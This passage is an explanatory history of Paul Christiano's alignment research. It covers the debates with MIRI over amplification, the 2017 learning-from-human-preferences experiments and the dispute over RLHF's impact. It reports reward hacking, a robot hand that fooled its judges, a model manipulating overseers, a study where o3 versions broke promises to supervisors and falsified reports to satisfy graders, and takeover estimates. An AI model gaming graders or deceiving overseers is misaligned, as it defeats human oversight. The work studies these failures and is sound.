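In his later proposals, Christiano assumed that powerful AI might come from techniques much like the existing ones, and looked for ways to make those techniques safe. He also required a scheme to be scalable, meaning that it should keep working as the underlying learning algorithms improved, without needing too many extra resources. For example, if an ordinary system could design a rocket when that was the best way to reach its own goal, an approval-directed one should be able to design the rocket for its operator with similar resources. Otherwise, people in a hurry would use the unsafe system.

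MIRI wanted to settle more of the theory first, including how an ideal agent should make decisions, reason about itself and handle uncertainty about mathematics. In an exchange about the 2012 proposal, Yudkowsky had explained that he expected advanced AI to bring many small problems, any one of which could be fatal, and thought researchers could not anticipate them from experience. If he is right, researchers who test their schemes on weak systems will mostly learn about the problems of weak systems. Without a theory of good reasoning, they might also fail to recognise when a powerful system reasons badly.

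In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano questioned whether people had to work out decision theory themselves. A system that stays under human direction could help them do so later, and could change its methods when they did. He accepted that decision theory might still help to explain how a system built from many simple parts comes to pursue a goal as a whole, and thought this was the best reason to study it. In 2018 he said more bluntly that MIRI's work on foundations looked to him like "procrastinating on the key difficulties". He thought theory could replace his approach only if developers avoided large-scale machine learning altogether, which would be a serious handicap.

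Christiano's and MIRI's research agendas overlapped. Taylor (2016) and three colleagues at MIRI surveyed eight research areas for making machine learning systems safe, and one of their questions was how to train systems to take actions that overseers can meaningfully assess. Zhu wrote that some of the guarantees Christiano wanted might need substantial progress on research like MIRI's. The two sides disagreed about timing, and who was right depends on whether dangerous failures show up in weak systems first. AI researchers could work on Christiano's approach with the tools they already used, but that advantage would matter little if Yudkowsky was right about the warning signs from weak systems.

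### Whether the loop preserves alignment

Yudkowsky set out his objections on 16 March 2018 in a critique that MIRI (2018) published in May with Christiano's replies. He began with a point they agreed on, that a system made of well-meaning parts need not be well-meaning. For example, people following instructions for moving symbols around could together run a dangerous program that none of them understood. He asked what extra assumption would rule this out. Christiano replied that misalignment comes from specific pressures within a system, and that he hoped to combine agents in ways that made them more capable without adding such pressures.

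Christiano's proposal depends on whether people can do hard thinking in short pieces. Yudkowsky imagined workers who each live for one day, start out knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that relies on advanced calculus. If they did it by blindly running a larger program, their good intentions would not affect what the program did. Christiano thought people could divide up much more of this work than Yudkowsky expected, and proposed settling the question with experiments on simpler tasks. Ought, a research organisation, had begun collecting examples of people breaking down questions.

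Zhu defended the idea by estimating how long people with different IQs would need to prove Fermat's last theorem, which took mathematicians more than three centuries. A person with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic might prove it in 2,000 years. If someone with an IQ of 160 needs 100 years to match one year of that person's progress, and the same ratio holds for each further 20-point drop, then a person with an IQ of 120 would need 2,000 × 100³ = 2 billion years. HCH is meant to provide that much thought. But the constant ratio is a guess, and Yudkowsky doubted that any number of short-lived workers of below-average intelligence would ever invent the wheel.

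Zhu also described a stronger version of HCH, in which the workers share a memory and act rather like ants in a colony. This version can accumulate knowledge that no worker has time to learn, such as the calculus needed to build a rocket. It also brings back Yudkowsky's problem, because a worker does not know what the system as a whole is doing.

Some skills may not divide into smaller tasks. Zhu referred readers to comments on this by Wei Dai, a regular critic of Christiano's proposals, and gave translation as an example. A fluent translator usually can't explain why a phrase sounds right, so there are no reasons for the helpers to divide up and check. Zhu recalled Christiano responding that at some point the system would have to rely on a brute statistical pattern without breaking it down further. That may be fine for translation, but it is less reassuring for decisions about people or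 politics, where a learned pattern could hide a bias that no one in the tree can see. In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano invited arguments that his approach was doomed and listed parts of cognition that might defeat amplification.

Even when a question divides neatly, mistakes can add up. If each of the 121 consultations in the example is right 99% of the time and any mistake spoils the result, the final answer is right only about 30% of the time (0.99¹²¹). Christiano proposed "reliability amplification", which combines several unreliable answers into a dependable one. Asking three people at each point and taking the majority answer would raise the figure to about 96%, provided that they make their mistakes independently. Copies of one model often won't, because they have the same training and blind spots. Christiano also worried about inputs, such as a strangely compelling argument,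 that could make a whole group of copies behave badly at once.

Errors can also build up from one round of the loop to the next. Christiano wanted the models to be "corrigible", meaning that they should be cautious about whether they were really helping and ask when unsure. He did not expect each model to copy its overseer's values exactly. He believed this attitude was simple enough to learn and would correct itself, because a cautious model would look for its own faults. If so, small errors would shrink from round to round. Zhu reported that Christiano had only an intuitive case for this and would be far more pessimistic about the whole approach if it proved wrong.

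A capable model might also manipulate the people who judge it. In *Concrete approval-directed agents*, Christiano distinguished attacks the overseer can recover from, such as a lie that another agent exposes, from attacks that leave no chance to respond, such as a threat or a break-in to the operator's computer. The loop's main protection is to audit occasional actions very thoroughly and penalize deception harshly. If the overseer audits one action in a hundred, the penalty has to be more than 99 times the model's gain from successful deception, and the audit has to catch the deception. Audits don't protect against honest persuasion, in which a model leads people to a terrible conclusion through steps they approve of. Zhu thought this could be a severe problem, but noted that a brilliant human adviser poses the same problem.

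Yudkowsky's hardest question was about behavior the overseer can't see. If developers reward a model for writing a program that solves a Rubik's Cube, they can easily test whether the program works, but not whether it also uses the computer's memory chips to send mobile phone signals. In Go, the rules determine who won, and that result provides an outside check on the whole training loop. Amplification has no such check for the questions that matter most.

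He agreed that a perfect imitation of a good person would avoid the problem, and said this idea was why Christiano's work still excited him. But he thought a machine able to imitate people so exactly would have to be more intelligent than they are, so developers would need to make a dangerous system safe before they could use the method. Christiano agreed that he couldn't rely on perfect imitation. He had once suggested training a very large number of predictors and discarding the ones that gave false answers, but by 2018 he had become pessimistic about it. He said that a method that made a system a million times slower was useless, and that even a tenfold slowdown was almost hopeless.

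His alternative was to let the overseer see into the model's reasoning, and to search in advance for situations where the model might behave badly. He said that proving either one impossible would largely convince him that his approach had failed. Both depend on understanding what goes on inside a neural network. Zhu listed this among the open problems, along with guaranteeing a system's worst behaviour and amplifying a model without introducing new aims.

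## The 2017 experiments on learning from human comparisons

Approval-directed agents and amplification both need a machine that can learn from a person's judgments. Christiano later recalled that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought this was impractical because the judgments would cost too much. He and his co-authors tested the idea at OpenAI on simulated robots and video games.

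### From essays to machine learning

In a June 2016 paper, Amodei, Christiano and colleagues tried to give machine learning researchers safety problems they could experiment on immediately. They thought discussing superintelligence often led to needless speculation, so they wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour caused by a badly chosen objective, careless training or another mistake in building a system.

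Their running example was a robot that cleans an office. If it earns reward for seeing no mess, it might disable its own vision, which they called reward hacking. It might also knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster, which is a negative side effect. Scalable oversight was the problem of getting the robot to throw out a sweet wrapper but keep a stray phone when it can't ask the staff about every object. The other two problems were how to explore safely, for example without trying a wet mop on an electrical socket, and how to cope with places unlike the ones it trained in.

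The obvious remedies often fail. A robot that loses reward for any change to the room will also try to stop people from moving things. Its designers could instead compare the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing, but a robot carrying a heavy box can cause harm by suddenly doing nothing.

Later that year, Christiano published a workshop paper with Finn, Abbeel and Levine, *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016). It showed that certain methods for inferring a goal from demonstrations are mathematically equivalent to generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces examples and another learns to tell them from real ones.

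### How the method works

Demonstrations are little help when no person can perform the task, such as making a one-legged simulated robot do a backflip. It is also hard to write a formula that rewards a good backflip, but most people know one when they see it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind, used that ability to train agents. Three processes run at the same time:

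1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more reward from a reward model, a network that predicts how good a piece of behaviour is.
2. A person watches pairs of clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better clip, calls a tie or answers "can't tell".
3. The reward model learns to predict all the choices people have made so far.

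The reward model gives a number to each moment of a clip. Write R₁ and R₂ for the totals over two clips. The model's predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

P(clip 1 preferred) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

With totals of 2 and 1, this is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Totals of 12 and 11 would give the same answer, because only the difference matters. Chess ratings similarly convert a gap in points into a chance of winning.

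Training adjusts the reward model to make people's choices more probable. The penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the chosen clip. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if they pick the second. Because people sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is obvious, the team assumed that 10% of answers were random. This assumption lowers the 73% to about 71% and caps predictions at 95%.

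The team normally trained three reward models on different samples of the comparisons and averaged their outputs. It generated ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and showed people the ones on which the three models' predictions differed most. The team called this method crude, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

### Results and failures

| Task | Human comparisons | Outcome |
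|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 per task | Close to training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Mixed |
| Repeated backflips | 900 | Consistent, with upright landings |
| Running on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour of human time |
| Keeping level with other cars in a racing game | About 1,300 | Worked for much of each run |

Christiano and colleagues compared their method with two baselines on the robots and the Atari games. One was ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. The other used synthetic feedback, in which a program always chose the clip with the higher true reward. To avoid giving the goal away, they also blacked out the score on the Atari screens and no longer ended an episode when a robot fell over, since the ending would give the agent information about the task.

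Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average, so a task needed between half an hour and five hours of their time. In an Atari run, the 5,500 pairs of clips covered at most 275,000 of the agent's 50 million steps, or 0.55%. The researchers estimated that the computing for one run cost about $25 and that five hours of labour cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, so human labour was no longer much more expensive than computing.

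On the robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward, though their learning was less stable. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, agents did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the reward model also rewarded behaviour that usually leads to success. Human comparisons typically ranged from half as useful as synthetic ones to equally useful, except with a robot called Ant, where human feedback worked better because the contractors had instructions to prefer a robot that was standing upright.

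The Atari games were harder. In Pong and BeamRider, training on 3,300 synthetic comparisons matched or came close to ordinary training, but in Breakout and Space Invaders it never matched it. In Qbert, the agent trained on human feedback failed to beat the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. Human feedback beat ordinary training in the racing game Enduro. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, so it earns little reward to learn from, whereas the human judges rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

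Small differences between the results from human and synthetic feedback mean little, because each human result comes from one run, while the others are averages of three or five. One author judged the clips for two of the robotics tasks, and the authors supplied the feedback for the backflip and the other new behaviours. The main result, that agents learned many tasks from a few hours of human judgment or less, doesn't depend on those differences. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), staff spent two hours writing a reward for the backflip by hand, and the result was much less elegant.

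In tests with synthetic comparisons, the team found that the method could fail badly when all the feedback came at the start of training. Some Pong agents trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and they repeated the same rally endlessly. The reward model had learned from the clumsy play of an untrained agent and captured only part of the true reward. As the agent improved, it reached situations that the early comparisons did not cover. The team concluded that people generally need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

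More feedback does not help if the judges are mistaken. OpenAI described a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but only appeared to do so, by putting its hand between the object and the camera. The team solved this by adding thick white lines to help the judges see depth. The methods in Christiano's thesis, from the same year, protected honest users against liars, but these judges were honest and wrong. The fix worked because the researchers could see the trick themselves, which they might not be able to do with a more capable system.

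### Whether Christiano invented RLHF

People often credit Christiano with inventing the method. In *Paul Christiano*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) wrote that Christiano "invented RLHF" at OpenAI, but said in the recorded introduction that he "helped invent" it. The second description is more accurate, though it also needs some qualification.

Researchers had been training agents on human ratings and rankings for years. Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as 2012 and 2014 work by Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag, which also fitted a reward to people's preferences and then trained an agent on it. Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli had used comparisons of short clips in 2012. TAMER, a system by W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, had also learned a reward from human feedback.

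The earlier systems were much simpler. Akrour's group worked on small discrete problems and on continuous ones with four degrees of freedom, and assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-chosen features. Wilson's group tested its method on simulated feedback. The 2017 team used deep neural networks, had no hand-chosen features for the Atari games, and worked with robots that had dozens of degrees of freedom. Its short clips let it collect about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group with less than ten times as much human time. The team said its work was new because it scaled human feedback up to modern reinforcement learning and taught agents much more complex behaviour.

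Christiano was the first of six authors. He had considered a version with artificial feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that starting with human feedback would be more convincing. In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, he called the method very simple and said that somebody would have developed it anyway, so his contribution was "mostly a case of acceleration".

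### From games to language models

From the start, Christiano wanted to use the method on language models, and he hoped to finish a first version in the first half of 2018. In mid-2017 Alec Radford helped him build a prototype with LSTMs, a kind of network that many language models used before the transformer. The results didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI around that time, started a larger team in 2018 that completed its first language project in 2019.

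Christiano took over the team when Irving left for DeepMind. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang, Christiano and colleagues collected human comparisons of summaries and used them to train a model to write better ones. Some of the team then began to apply the method to OpenAI's products, an effort Ryan Lowe eventually led. OpenAI later used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which it released in 2022, after Christiano had left.

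### The dispute over its effects

Christiano defended this work in 2023 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He saw RLHF as a basic solution that researchers needed to build before working productively on its failures. Harder proposals such as amplification and debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, also learn from expensive human judgments. If researchers had never tried the simple version, they could only have guessed which of its problems were real. The robot hand supports his argument because it was an actual case of a system fooling its judges.

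A critic in the comments replied that RLHF had made AI systems easier to sell. He attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, and argued that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and done as much for AI development as $10 billion of investment. Christiano thought ordinary training on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect. He thought ChatGPT made such an impression because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become, and that people would have found out by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

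Christiano and the critic were closer on the size of the effect than they first seemed. The critic put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano could accept. Christiano guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks. The critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks, and also worried about how many more companies had joined the race. He also cited Microsoft's chatbot Sydney, which behaved aggressively towards users, as evidence, but this relied on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF.

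Christiano argued that others would have developed RLHF anyway. If so, he is responsible for less of the benefit as well as less of the harm. The remaining benefit is a head start on harder problems, which he conceded had been worth less than he hoped. He had expected debate and amplification to give interesting results with fairly small language models, but he underestimated the size needed by a factor of about a hundred. He thought the best argument that the work had made little difference was that researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime.

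He acknowledged that alignment research can speed up AI development. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he said that getting AI to do what people want helps make the technology usable, including for authoritarian governments. He guessed that the publicity around ChatGPT had been harmful on balance, but much less harmful than a general acceleration of AI, because it also got governments to start preparing. He still thought that alignment work reduced the risk of an AI takeover enough to outweigh the time lost to faster AI development.

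### Reward-trained agents in 2026

The 2017 agents learned from a model of human judgments. AI companies now also use automatic graders, such as tests that check whether a program works. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied how training with such graders affects a model. They used versions of OpenAI's o3, without safety training, saved at different points in one run of reinforcement learning. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the automatic grader rewards finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.

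In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and then do a coding task that it could complete only by breaking the promise. These are the rates at which it did so:

| Version of o3 | Grader wants the task finished | Grader wants honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Training had made the model's behaviour depend much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. It had not simply made the model more dishonest, since the late version was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader wanted honesty. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a test about falsifying reports. They also taught the models conflicting preferences about harmless coding style choices. During training, the models sided more with the grader, while the way they resolved conflicts between other authorities,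 such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks.

The study provides little evidence about whether RLHF did harm. A company can train a model on automatic tests without any human comparisons, so such training could have developed without the 2017 paper. The study also did not test models trained on human judgments. A reward model is a grader too, and a system might learn to seek high marks from it for the same reason, but these results don't show how large that effect would be. In both kinds of training, a model that pursues high marks behaves like one that pursues its designers' goals until the grader makes a mistake.

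In September 2026 Christiano wrote that training agents to maximize reward could motivate them to undermine human control, seek power and cover their tracks. He had long thought this possible in theory, and said recent incidents suggested it was "not just a theoretical possibility". He was writing about reinforcement learning in general and did not distinguish between human judgments and automatic graders. In the November interview with Patel, he estimated that the risk of an AI takeover within a year was closer to 10% than 1%. He expected better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but thought no single current approach had a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control.
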